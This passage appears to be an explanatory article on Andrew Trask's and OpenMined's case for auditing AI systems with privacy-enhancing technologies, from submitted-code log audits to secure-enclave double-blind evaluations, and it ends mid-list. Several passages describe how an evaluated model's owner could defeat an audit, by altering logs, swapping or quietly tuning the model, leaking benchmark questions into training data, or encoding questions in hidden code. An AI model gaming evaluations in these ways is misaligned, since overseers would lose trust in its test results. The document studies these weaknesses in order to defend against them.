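# Andrew Trask's case for auditing AI systems with privacy-enhancing technologies

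## Trask's argument: answer the auditor's question without handing over the system

Andrew Trask is a machine learning researcher who works on privacy. He founded and leads OpenMined, an American nonprofit that builds open-source software for getting answers from data without seeing it. He is also an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute whose profile *Andrew Trask* lists him as a Senior Research Scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In much of his policy work, he argues that outside researchers and regulators can check an AI system by having approved questions computed on it, without receiving the system or the data behind it. The tools for this are privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which let people compute on information while limiting what anyone learns beyond the agreed result.

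The proposal is meant to end a stalemate in which outsiders need some kind of access to check an AI company's systems, but the company has reasons to refuse. Anyone with a copy of its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, can run and alter the model, and its logs contain what its users typed. OpenMined described the problem in its *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), which OpenMined's author page for Trask lists among his articles. The statement uses "direct access" to mean freedom to run any project on a system's code, weights, data or user logs. Researchers whom the companies did not pay could almost never get it. OpenMined made the same case to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency then preparing a report on AI accountability, arguing that privacy-enhancing technologies remove the need to choose between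 full access and none. OpenMined builds the software that it recommends.

### Four problems with sharing information

The theory behind the proposal is older than the policy work. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) used the name "structured transparency" for arrangements that enforce who may learn what, when, and for what use. A secret ballot is an ancient example, because it lets everyone learn the count without learning how their neighbours voted. The underlying idea of privacy comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that people mostly care whether information reaches the right places, and care less about restricting it as such. OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* gives the example of patients who share medical details with a doctor but would object if the same details went to an employer.

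The 2020 paper identifies three problems that make such arrangements hard to build. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), which Trask co-wrote, applied the framework to AI and added a fourth. The 2024 revision of the original paper, *Structured Transparency* (Trask, Garfinkel and colleagues), includes all four.

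The problem arises because information can be copied. Someone who sends a photograph to a friend cannot control where the friend forwards it. Losing control of model weights has larger consequences. Bluemke and colleagues point out that once a laboratory publishes the weights, it can no longer verify how people use the model. A licence may let the laboratory sue over misuse, but only afterwards, and only if it finds out. In the 2024 revision, each party decides whether to share by weighing the expected loss from misuse against the expected benefit of working together, and the collaboration goes ahead only if the benefit is larger for every party. Each of n parties has to trust the other n − 1 with its information, so the number of trust relationships is n(n − 1), which is 6 for three parties and 90 for ten.

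The bundling problem is that people often cannot share one fact without sharing others. A barman who checks a driving licence to see whether a customer is old enough to drink also sees the customer's height and eye colour. The customer cannot cut out the date of birth and show only that, because the barman believes the date only when he sees it next to the photograph. An auditor who wants a few error rates from an AI system has the same problem if she has to inspect the whole system before she can believe them.

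The edit problem, added in 2023, is that a recipient cannot tell whether the sender has altered the information. A tenant can change a figure on a bank statement before sending it to a landlord. Similarly, a company could modify a model after the auditor approved it and before customers received it.

One old remedy is a trusted third party, such as a tax inspector who reads a company's books so that the public does not have to. But the inspector then knows everything in the books, and somebody has to oversee the inspector. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem ("recursive enforcement" in the 2024 revision). A regulator with a copy of every leading model would have this problem and would also be a tempting target for thieves.

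Trask and colleagues concede that once a recipient has a copy, no technique can undo that. The rest of their strategy follows from this concession. The owner should not hand over a copy in the first place, and engineers should work on the other problems, which force owners to hand over so much.

### Five guarantees and the techniques behind them

The framework breaks structured transparency into five guarantees, which Trask and colleagues explain using the example of a letter. The envelope gives input privacy, and leaving sensitive details out of the text gives output privacy. The signature gives input verification, and the wax seal gives output verification. Sending the letter in a safe with a combination lock gives flow governance. Not every case needs all five. The Open University's *Structured Transparency* recommends deciding which guarantee a project needs before picking a technique.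 This is sensible advice, because people in the field tend to start from a favourite tool.

Input privacy means that people can process information without being able to read it. In an audit, the researcher gets a result computed from the model and its logs without seeing either. Several techniques provide this, and they hide different things from different people. Federated analysis runs the researcher's code where the data is stored and returns only the result, so the researcher does not see the data, but the data's owner can read the code. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data while it stays encrypted, so even the operator of the computer learns nothing from it. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that encrypts what it holds in memory and can prove which software it is running.

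Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In a common version, each party splits its numbers into random-looking pieces and gives one piece to each of the others. They calculate on the pieces, and only the recombined result is meaningful. Ben Garfinkel, a co-author of all three papers, gave a policing example in a 2018 talk. Someone robs three banks, and the police want to know whose phone was near all three. Traditionally, they would collect tens of thousands of people's records from the phone masts and compare them. With secure computation, they get only the one or two names that appear on every list.

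Several of these methods can in theory handle any computation, but in practice they add a lot of overhead. Homomorphic encryption needs heavy calculation even for simple tasks, while secure multi-party computation needs less calculation but sends many more messages between the parties. This overhead matters because a large language model performs billions of operations for each word it produces. Both the 2020 and the 2023 paper report that the field lacked general-purpose software for widespread use.

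An answer can reveal the inputs even when they are hidden. If a firm publishes a team's average salary in May and again in June, after one person has left, anyone who knows the size of the team can work out what that person earned. Output privacy is the guarantee against this sort of inference. Its main technique is differential privacy, which adds measured random noise to a result so that it reveals almost nothing about any one person in the data. The strength of the protection depends on a number, ε. Adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

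For a simple count of users, the typical noise is about 1/ε. When ε is 0.1, the count is typically off by about ten, which is a large error for a count of twenty people but negligible for twenty million. OpenMined acknowledges this problem for small platforms in a footnote to the Senate statement, and replies that the most influential AI systems have immense numbers of users. The ε values of successive answers also add up, so each additional question an auditor asks about the same records weakens the protection.

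Input verification lets the auditor confirm where the inputs came from, for instance that the model under test is the version the company says it is. The usual tool is a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If someone alters the file, the signature no longer matches. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, a customer could prove she is over eighteen without giving her date of birth. Neither tool guarantees that the signer is honest, because a company can doctor its logs before signing them and the signature will still be valid.

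Output verification lets an auditor check that the company ran the code she sent, without changing it, when the audit runs on the company's machines. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish this for some computations. So can attestation, a signed report from an enclave's hardware identifying the loaded software. Trask and colleagues combine output verification with input privacy to answer the recursive oversight problem. An auditor who learns only the results of a few targeted tests, and can check that the tests ran properly, does not become another all-knowing party whom someone must watch.

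Flow governance concerns who may change the rules. An everyday example is a safe-deposit box that opens only with several keys. Secure multi-party computation can divide control of an AI model in a similar way, so that no calculation runs until enough of the parties take part. Bluemke and colleagues suggest giving shares of this control to funding bodies or to groups that defend vulnerable people. Cryptography can enforce a rule that three key-holders must agree, but choosing those key-holders is a political decision.

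### From encrypted crime detection to the Senate

Trask had the central idea before he applied it to audits of AI companies. His blog post *Safe crime detection* (Trask, 2017) proposed a form of surveillance that would invade only the privacy of criminals. A neural network under homomorphic encryption would look for signs of crime in people's data without revealing the data or how the detector worked. His prototype sorted spam from ordinary messages and was not yet a tool for catching terrorists. The Internet Society (2023) has since warned that some claims about using homomorphic encryption to scan for illegal content are unrealistic and could mislead policymakers.

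Garfinkel's 2018 talk made the same point with the example of a police officer who wants to know whether a bag holds a bomb. The officer can open the bag and see everything inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer learns only whether there is a bomb. The Senate statement of November 2023 used a similar example, with a drug-sniffing dog, and cited Trask's 2017 post in a footnote. But while the 2017 post was about the state searching citizens, in the statement researchers acting for the public would search companies.

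OpenMined argues that AI companies resist outside research because they fear misuse. In its view, they mainly fear what else a researcher might observe while answering an appropriate research question, such as private messages or trade secrets, and seldom the answer itself. OpenMined calls the exposure of this other information "collateral information leakage". PETs can stop the leakage by letting an outsider get the answer to nearly any statistical question without getting the answer to any other. Instead of deciding whether it trusts the researcher with sensitive information, the company then only has to decide "should this question be answered?" and whether the proposed calculation is the right way to ask it.

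OpenMined's main example is a study of whether using an AI system is associated with mental health problems. The platform has records of how the system behaved towards each user, while medical institutions, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), hold health data. Neither side will release its records. A researcher who visits the platform's headquarters or queries it through a fixed interface sees at most half of the data she needs. Public data does not help, because neither side can safely publish its records. The closest work OpenMined could cite, from MIT, linked universities' adoption of AI-powered platforms with mental health problems among students, but it could not show which algorithm affected which students, or how.

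With PETs, according to OpenMined's statement, a researcher in a New York apartment could propose a computation to run across the CDC's data in Atlanta and the platform's data in Silicon Valley. Secure computation would join the records, and differential privacy would add enough noise to the result to protect each patient. She would learn the answer and "absolutely no other private information". Joining the records requires a way to recognise the same person in both datasets, and OpenMined does not explain how this would be done. It does qualify the scenario with "in theory", and it lists what was missing in 2023: sturdier software, access to third-party data like the CDC's, and regulatory channels. Its evidence that the approach was viable was a pilot on recommender systems, which used OpenMined's PySyft software and was run under the Christchurch Call, an international initiative.

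### What the argument takes for granted

In some audits, the auditor knows beforehand what to look for. An auditor who suspects that a recommender system steers teenagers towards diet videos, for example, can write a test and submit it. But a good deal of AI research starts earlier, when someone reads a few hundred conversations, notices something odd, and only then forms a hypothesis. Trask's arrangement rules out that kind of reading. The researcher could explore by asking many small questions instead, but each would need approval and use up some of the privacy protection.

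OpenMined also assumes that aggregate results are enough. It says the goal of safety research is to learn about effects on large groups, except in the most extreme cases of harm to an individual. That is right for the mental health study, but much less convincing for a model that gives usable instructions for a weapon once in a million conversations, because the investigator needs to see that one conversation. The broader framework allows for this, since the search for the bank robber also returns a specific name, but the promise that the researcher learns nothing about anyone in particular would no longer hold.

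The weakest step, however, is the claim about what companies fear. OpenMined's own list of their concerns includes legal and public relations risks. If the study finds that a platform's users become depressed, the finding itself is a problem for the company, even if nothing else leaks. Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty. Differential privacy hides individuals but deliberately reveals general patterns, and how a system treats its users in general may be just what a competitor wants to know. In its case study *OpenMined* on the British government's website, the nonprofit wrote that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight, but even if that is true, a company can still refuse an audit because it dislikes the question.

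Trask and colleagues were more careful in 2020, when they set aside the question of which information flows are good and wrote only about how to enforce a flow once somebody has chosen it. They called the tools "morally agnostic" and gave the example of a firm that trains an algorithm on people's online activity under flawless encryption, then uses the results to manipulate them. They said one must ask "ideal for whom?" about any supposedly ideal flow.

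The public seems to ask something similar. When Google used encryption to match its data with credit-card purchases, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Homomorphic Encryption Signals the Future for Socially Valuable Research on Private Data* praised the cryptography, but the main theme of the press coverage was that Google knew what people had bought. Sniffer dogs have met the same resistance. *Searching for the right balance*, a commentary on a Supreme Court of Canada ruling, welcomed the court's refusal to treat a sniff as just a reading of odours, because that view ignores the police walking dogs down corridors. Patients might likewise object to the use of their records in the CDC study, however little of them anyone saw.

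Much therefore depends on who approves the questions. Bluemke and colleagues would let several parties share that power. The Senate statement calls for regulatory channels but does not specify whether a regulator could approve a question over the company's objection.

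## Auditing by submitted code, and how it differs from structured access

OpenMined's June 2023 tutorial *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, which lists Trask as first author, demonstrates the simplest form of the audit he proposes. It uses PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for submitting, approving and running code on data or models that someone else holds. In the example, an auditor wants to know how toxic the responses of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, have been. The model's owner has a log of prompts and responses, which OpenMined generated for the exercise.

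The owner starts a PySyft server and loads the real log and a mock version with the same size and columns but invented contents. The auditor registers an account, downloads the mock log and writes a short program that feeds each response to a ready-made hate-speech classifier and collects the scores. When the program works on the mock log, she submits it and asks to run it once on the real one. The owner reads the code, tries it on the mock log and may suggest changes. If the owner approves, the program runs on the real log and the auditor downloads the scores. In this simplest form of federated analysis, she never sees a real prompt or response.

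OpenMined told the Senate that a company would only have to decide whether a question should be answered. In the tutorial, however, the owner runs the program and looks at the real result before releasing it, so the company gets to approve the answer as well as the question. The example also adds no noise. The classifier gives one score per response, and the owner has to judge by eye whether a list of these scores reveals anything confidential.

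### Why Trask starts with the user log

Most people would test an AI model by typing prompts into it, which OpenMined calls "primarily speculative" because the tester has to guess what users will ask. A log records users' actual prompts and the model's responses. It is also the easiest thing to audit, since it is a fixed table and nobody has to run the model.

This choice reflects OpenMined's view that auditing is "not principally about AI models" but about whether people's lives get better or worse when they use them. OpenMined compares prompting a model to the early stage of a drug trial, when scientists try the compound in test tubes. It wants AI audits to reach the equivalent of the later stage, when scientists give the drug to patients and count how many recover. It also points out that companies themselves often lack the data such an audit would need. For example, a social media company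 knows which picture it showed a teenager, but not whether she skipped dinner because of it.

The user log in that example also falls short of the goal, because it ends when the user closes the app and so does not record the skipped dinner. As in the CDC example, the auditor would need someone else's records too, and the tutorial leaves that harder problem to secure enclaves and secure multi-party computation. OpenMined does not discuss another limit, which is that a model has no user log until someone uses it. A regulator who wants to know before release whether a model would help someone build a weapon has to prompt it, however speculative that is.

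### Open release, site visits and fixed interfaces

OpenMined compares its procedure with three older ones. In open release, the owner publishes the model or data and anyone can use it to investigate any question, but the owner permanently loses control of it. The British government's case study *OpenMined* adds that auditors with their own copy may need large computers to run it, and that the copy can come to differ from the version customers use.

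With on-site access, the information stays in a building and the auditor goes there to study it. The US government does this at its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. A researcher with special sworn status enters without electronic devices, analyses the data on a secure computer, submits her code and leaves without her results. An employee reviews the code, runs it and sends her the output. She can ask almost anything, but she has to travel and wait. Trask's procedure is much the same, except that the auditor doesn't have to visit a site.

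The third option is an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The owner decides in advance what kinds of request the API will accept, and outsiders can make as many as the owner allows. OpenMined equates this with structured access, which needs a fuller explanation than the tutorial gives.

### The case for structured access

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) is mainly about how developers could let people use models that might do harm. Under structured access, users interact with the model under the developer's controls. Some controls govern who may use the model and for what. Others prevent users from getting enough information to modify or reproduce the model and so bypass those rules. His early example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered through an API. OpenAI could monitor how people used it, cut off anyone who broke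 the rules, and change the rules later.

Shevlane argues that a developer cannot get the same control by choosing which pieces of information to publish, because once users know enough to run a model, they can use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the final piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive, but determined users could find substitutes online. Shevlane therefore distinguishes structured transparency, which governs what somebody knows about a system, from structured access, which also governs what they can do with it.

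The main advantage of an API for a researcher is speed. She can send a thousand prompts, read the answers and send a thousand different ones without asking anyone to approve her code. To see how much research this supports, Bucknall and Trager (2023) classified 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety relied on an API alone, but none of the 19 on aligning models with users' preferences did, nor did any of the 25 on models' inner workings. The interviewees thought that plenty of useful evaluation was still possible with only prompts and responses, though seven described access as a major constraint on which projects they took up.

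Bucknall and Trager propose a better interface, a "research API" that would show the probabilities behind a model's choice of words, let researchers train the model further, and keep old versions available so that others can repeat an experiment. Trusted researchers would get more access than others.

OpenMined objects that any such interface confines researchers to the questions its builders foresaw. An API works well when everyone asks variations of the same question, but when the questions differ, the owner has to keep hiring engineers to extend it, and can decline a request because the extension costs too much. For instance, an auditor cannot use an interface that accepts prompts to find out how often real users received toxic replies, because it isn't connected to the log. Under Trask's procedure, the auditor writes the missing function herself and the owner decides whether to add it.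 OpenMined calls this a "user-customized" version of structured access.

The criticism is fair to the APIs of 2023 but less fair to structured access as Shevlane conceived it. He had already suggested that a researcher could upload a tool for analysing a model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results. His *Sharing Powerful AI Models* even named OpenMined as one of the groups building the infrastructure. Bucknall and Trager likewise list OpenMined's mock-data method among the technical options worth exploring. The two camps differ mostly over how much of the interface the owner should build beforehand.

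Unusual questions still take work in Trask's version, but the work moves from engineers who extend an API to reviewers who must read a stranger's program and spot any leak in it. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), which Trask co-wrote, sketches a way to automate this review by having a language model check each request against the owner's written rules. An owner who worries about hidden leaks may not want to rely on that check.

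### What the added noise protects

An owner who has approved the code can still add differential privacy to the result, though this makes the result less accurate.

Suppose the auditor asks how many users received a toxic reply, and the owner allows ε = 0.5 for the answer. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε = 2. Its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8. This noise is negligible if the true count is 30,000. But if the count is 3, the error has a better than one-in-five chance of being at least as large as the count, and the auditor cannot tell whether anyone received a toxic reply.

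If the owner allows an ε of 1 for the whole audit and the auditor divides it equally among 100 questions, each question gets 0.01. The scale of the noise rises to 100 and its standard deviation to about 141. That is still less than half a percent of 30,000, but it would hide a problem that affected fifty people. The noise also has to grow if one person can affect the count more than once. If a single user might have received up to twenty toxic replies, a count of those replies needs twenty times as much noise for the same protection.

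The noise protects the people in the data, but not trade secrets or model weights. If an auditor submitted a program that copied out the weights, the owner would have to stop it by reviewing the code or restricting what the program could return.

### The Christchurch Call pilot

The procedure had its main trial on real platforms through the Christchurch Call, which the leaders of New Zealand and France set up after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. A New Zealand government report found that online content had helped to radicalise him. Members of the Call promised to examine whether their algorithms steered users towards such material, but they then had to negotiate how outsiders could inspect them.

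In September 2022 the Call announced its Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, a partnership between New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter that would use OpenMined's tools. RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that New Zealand and Microsoft were paying for the project, which would cost about US$1.5 million over nine months. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter. Luczak-Roesch (2022), in *What does Elon Musk's Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?*, wrote that the entire team the New Zealand government had planned to work with was gone, and doubted that anything would come of the project. It did lead to deployments at other companies. OpenMined's own case study lists only LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion, although Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, mention a collaboration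 with Twitter.

Four outside researchers, three in the United States and one in Britain, sent queries to the two companies. LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows. According to OpenDP, the project whose differential privacy software the researchers used, each row recorded the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session. LinkedIn's data managers set a privacy budget (a limit on ε) for each query. Dailymotion supplied 10 million records of video recommendations, along with its own score of how violent or sexual each video was. Its staff reviewed every query by hand rather than requiring differential privacy.

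The researchers asked whether Dailymotion's algorithms favoured "suggestive" videos. Beers and Toner report that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive ones. According to Wagh and colleagues, the main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of suggestiveness scores, while two others recommended only videos from the lower half. The researchers also measured how unequally the algorithms spread recommendations, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets the same share and approaches 1 when one item gets everything. Dailymotion's main algorithm scored 0.68, with the top 10% of videos receiving 75% of recommendations. LinkedIn's AI ranker scored 0.31 and its traditional one 0.28, each with an uncertainty of 0.02, so their scores were hard to distinguish.

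The researchers made real findings about private systems without seeing the underlying records, but the findings are modest. On LinkedIn, technology, finance and law appeared two to three times as often as one would expect from their share of American employment. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that their method can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases". But LinkedIn is a networking site for professionals, so its posts would probably lean towards office work whatever the algorithm did. To find a bias in the ranking, one would have to compare the posts that reached the top with those that could have.

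More importantly, the reported studies did not test whether either platform promoted extremist content, which was the reason for the initiative. They also did not measure what happened to people after they watched a video or read a post, although OpenMined regards that as the true goal of an audit. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* suggests adding data on real-world effects as a next step.

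The pilot also exposed a weakness in mock data. Wagh and colleagues write that the LinkedIn queries would have been impossible without mock data, but it was smaller and tidier than the real data and had few of its extreme values. Analyses that worked on the mock data ran into problems on the real data, and the researchers had to make repeated requests to learn what the real data looked like. Under differential privacy, each of those requests uses up some of the privacy budget.

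An auditor should not draw conclusions from the mock data. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, simulated audits of whether algorithms disadvantage particular groups, and found that synthetic data tended to hide the disparities. Differentially private totals did much better and could support accurate measures of fairness. But they could not show why a disparity existed, so the researchers want such totals to supplement access to individual records, not replace it.

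The pilot was more successful as a demonstration of convenience. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion and the researchers avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. But OpenMined warned in its case study at the time that PySyft was not ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

### The owner's veto

LinkedIn and Dailymotion volunteered and could have turned down any question. Beers and Toner acknowledge that owners have had this right in every deployment so far. A company can therefore turn down questions that might embarrass it.

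Bluemke and colleagues proposed sharing the decision about whether to allow an audit. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research weigh each project. But a company that can refuse an audit can also refuse such a board, so the remaining option is legislation. Beers and Toner argue that once the technology has dealt with privacy, security and intellectual property, policymakers can concentrate on giving researchers legal backing. They cite the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in the United States, which would require social media companies to provide information for projects vetted by the National Science Foundation.

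The European Union already has a duty of this kind. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers LinkedIn and other online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator can require such a company to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. The company can ask for changes if access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Submitted code could well be a suitable alternative. However, Article 40 does not cover an AI developer merely because it has trained a powerful model.

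Even a strong legal duty would have to specify when the company gives its approval. Under the tutorial's procedure, a company could approve the code, then withhold the result because it disliked it. Making approval final before the code runs on real data would prevent this. But the company could then no longer check the result for leaks before releasing it, so it would probably want differential privacy or a similar safeguard on everything that leaves the server.

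### Whether the data is genuine

An auditor who never sees the log cannot easily tell whether it is the right one. The owner could remove the worst conversations before loading it, or send back an invented score. OpenMined describes five setups of increasing cost and complexity, and acknowledges that in the first, the auditor has to trust the owner to be honest about what it offers for audit. The third to fifth add progressively more verification, until faking or swapping the material becomes very difficult.

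The tutorial demonstrates only the first and simplest setup. The Christchurch Call pilot used it too, so its researchers had to trust the platforms' data. In 2025, Beers and Toner still described checks for deleted logs and substituted models as possible additions to future setups. Attestation alone would not reveal a conversation that the owner deleted before the audit.

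## Secure enclaves: testing a secret model with secret questions

In the audits described so far, the owner reads the auditor's program before running it. That does little harm when the program counts toxic replies in a log. But if the program contains test questions, the company being tested sees them. The questions might then end up in the training data for its next model, either deliberately or because an automatic log kept a copy, and a model trained on them can score well without being any safer.

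Test questions do seem to leak into models' training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence that this had happened with about half of them. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that leaked questions inflate scores, and inflate them more for larger models.

An evaluator can avoid the problem if the model's weights are public, because she can run the model on her own computers. But the owner of a proprietary model will not give her the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to keep a benchmark secret. Instead, the evaluator normally sends her questions through the company's API and relies on a contract or promise that the company will not store them. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac,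 Messing and Lum (2026) add that secrecy matters most for tests of hacking ability and tests by government bodies.

In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator never sees the model's weights and the model's owner never sees the questions. Trask's method is to put the weights and the questions inside a secure enclave.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

Chipmakers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud provider they do not fully trust. Such a provider could read a customer's data, or run a different program and send back made-up results.

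At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. That key disappears when the enclave stops.

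Encryption stops outsiders from reading the data, but the program inside the enclave still can, so users need to know what that program is. The enclave measures its software as it loads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software at all. Each layer takes the fingerprint of the next before handing over control, from the firmware up through the operating system to the application. The fingerprints go into a report called an attestation, which is signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

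To use a fingerprint, the evaluator has to know which software it belongs to, and reproducible builds let her check. The developers publish their source code and set up the build so that everyone who compiles it gets an identical file, and therefore an identical fingerprint. The evaluator can compile the code herself or rely on someone she trusts to do it. Even one honest person can expose a substitution by publishing a different fingerprint.

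Before sending any data, she checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones she expects. She also gives the enclave a random number to include in its report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, which ties her encrypted connection to the software she checked.

The software also has to be safe. If the operating system allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the attestation went out. An enclave's operating system therefore disables the keyboard, screen and remote login, and its applications can send out few messages or none.

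### From one customer to two

All of this protects one customer from a cloud provider, but in a double-blind evaluation, two customers of the same machine need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain this with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. With an enclave, the millionaires can agree on a short public program that takes in both balances, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Each millionaire checks the attestation and then sends in a balance.

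An evaluation works the same way, with weights and test questions in place of the balances:

1. One party rents an enclave and starts it. Its only special power is that it can switch the machine off.
2. Both parties check the attestation. They can swap mock versions of the model and the questions if they need them to write their code.
3. Each uploads its code and its secret files over an encrypted connection, and reviews the other's code.
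4. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it, and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it.
5. The enclave shuts down and its memory key is gone.

The parties agree on who receives the result before the test runs, unlike in the submitted-code procedure. If only the evaluator receives it, an owner who hosts the enclave can still shut it down, but only without knowing the score.

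### Approving code that neither side can read

The millionaires could read their whole program. But a model's owner has trade secrets in the code that runs the model, and the evaluator may have some in the code that grades the answers, so each side would have to approve code it is not allowed to see.

Trask and colleagues' solution is to let the model's owner black out portions of the code, as long as those portions call only functions on an approved list. This is possible because even an original model's code mostly adds and multiplies tables of numbers, using functions from public libraries such as PyTorch. The list includes adding two tables but excludes anything that opens a network connection. An OpenMined tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden portions when the code is submitted. The evaluator still cannot tell what the hidden code calculates, but she knows that it cannot send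 her questions over the network. She can hide parts of her own grading code under the same rule.

The list restricts where information can go, but it doesn't prevent the calculation from being rigged. Hidden code that only adds and multiplies could still make a model more cautious than the version the public uses. Information can also leave the enclave in the result. Hidden code could in principle encode some of the evaluator's questions there, so she has to be careful about letting the owner receive it.

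### Why not rely on cryptography alone?

Secure multi-party computation needs no special chip. Suppose three AI companies want to know how many serious incidents they had in total last year, but none will reveal its own number. Company A had 12, B had 30 and C had 7. Each splits its number into three pieces that add up to it, counting only the last two digits of the sum. A picks 45 and 81 at random, so its third piece must be 86, because 45 + 81 + 86 = 212, which ends in 12. A keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. B and C do the same.

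| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's number (12) | 45 | 81 | 86 |
| B's number (30) | 17 | 64 | 49 |
| C's number (7) | 92 | 38 | 77 |
| Last two digits of the column's sum | 54 | 83 | 12 |

Each company announces the sum of its column. The announcements add up to 149, so the total is 49. B has seen only one piece of A's number, 81, and would have been just as likely to see 81 if A had had no incidents. B can subtract its own 30 from the total and learn that A and C had 19 between them, but any method that reveals the total would let B do this.

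Addition is fast because each company works alone on the pieces it holds. To multiply two secret numbers, the companies generally have to exchange more messages. This slows down language models, which spend most of their running time multiplying weights (the owner's secret) by numbers derived from the prompt (the evaluator's secret).

Homomorphic encryption doesn't need those messages. The evaluator would encrypt her questions, the owner would run the model on the encrypted questions, and she would decrypt the answers. In theory this is the better arrangement, because the weights stay with the owner and nobody has to trust a chipmaker. But the heavy computation is still an obstacle, and the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls both methods "expensive, esoteric techniques".

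An enclave decrypts the data inside its protected hardware and does ordinary arithmetic on it. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5% on the H100, the NVIDIA processor used in their pilots, but they take that figure from NVIDIA and report no measurement of their own. Even with a slowdown several times larger, an enclave would be the only one of the three that could plausibly run a large model today. However, the evaluator has to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of relying on a mathematical guarantee.

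### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined first tried this across two organisations in 2024, with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. It used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, in place of the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud.

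With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the computation and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and writing and approving the test took the rest, about 96% of the time.

Trask and colleagues conclude that human procedure is now the obstacle. They are probably right, but the 96% is weak evidence for it, because asking a tiny model five questions takes almost no computing. A real benchmark has thousands of questions, and running it would take a larger share of the time. Agreement would also take longer, because lawyers and security staff would check a real secret more carefully than they would check GPT-2. Trask and colleagues list the time each organisation needed to get internal approvals as something to measure, but give no number for it.

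The participants complained that the process showed them too much technical detail, and asked for something like the padlock in a web browser. The researcher in the pilot could also see the model's full architecture. That did not matter with GPT-2, but no company would accept it for a private model.

### The 2026 test of Gemini

The first double-blind evaluation with real secrets on both sides followed in the summer of 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had launched the nonprofit that January. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's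 AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation, using its own private questions to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

The test ran in an enclave on Google's cloud, with a single H100. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them itself. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score was published. The technical paper has no scores or running times either. Isaac and colleagues say that policymakers and businesses need benchmarks they can trust, but this run gave them no results. It did show that two organisations would put real secrets into the same enclave, which the 2024 pilot had not shown.

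The choice of model made that easier. Google and OpenMined call it "frontier class", a generous description. According to MINT Research, Google had described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest of its Gemini 2.5 models, and it had been generally available since July 2025. It fitted on one processor. Trask and colleagues want to move on to clusters of many processors with encrypted connections between them, which the largest models require. In their 2024 post, they warned that the timing of messages between processors in a large cluster could leak information about the model.

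The paper is frank about where the run fell short of the design:

- Google could not rebuild Flash-Lite from public library functions within the project, so proprietary functions remained and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted it.
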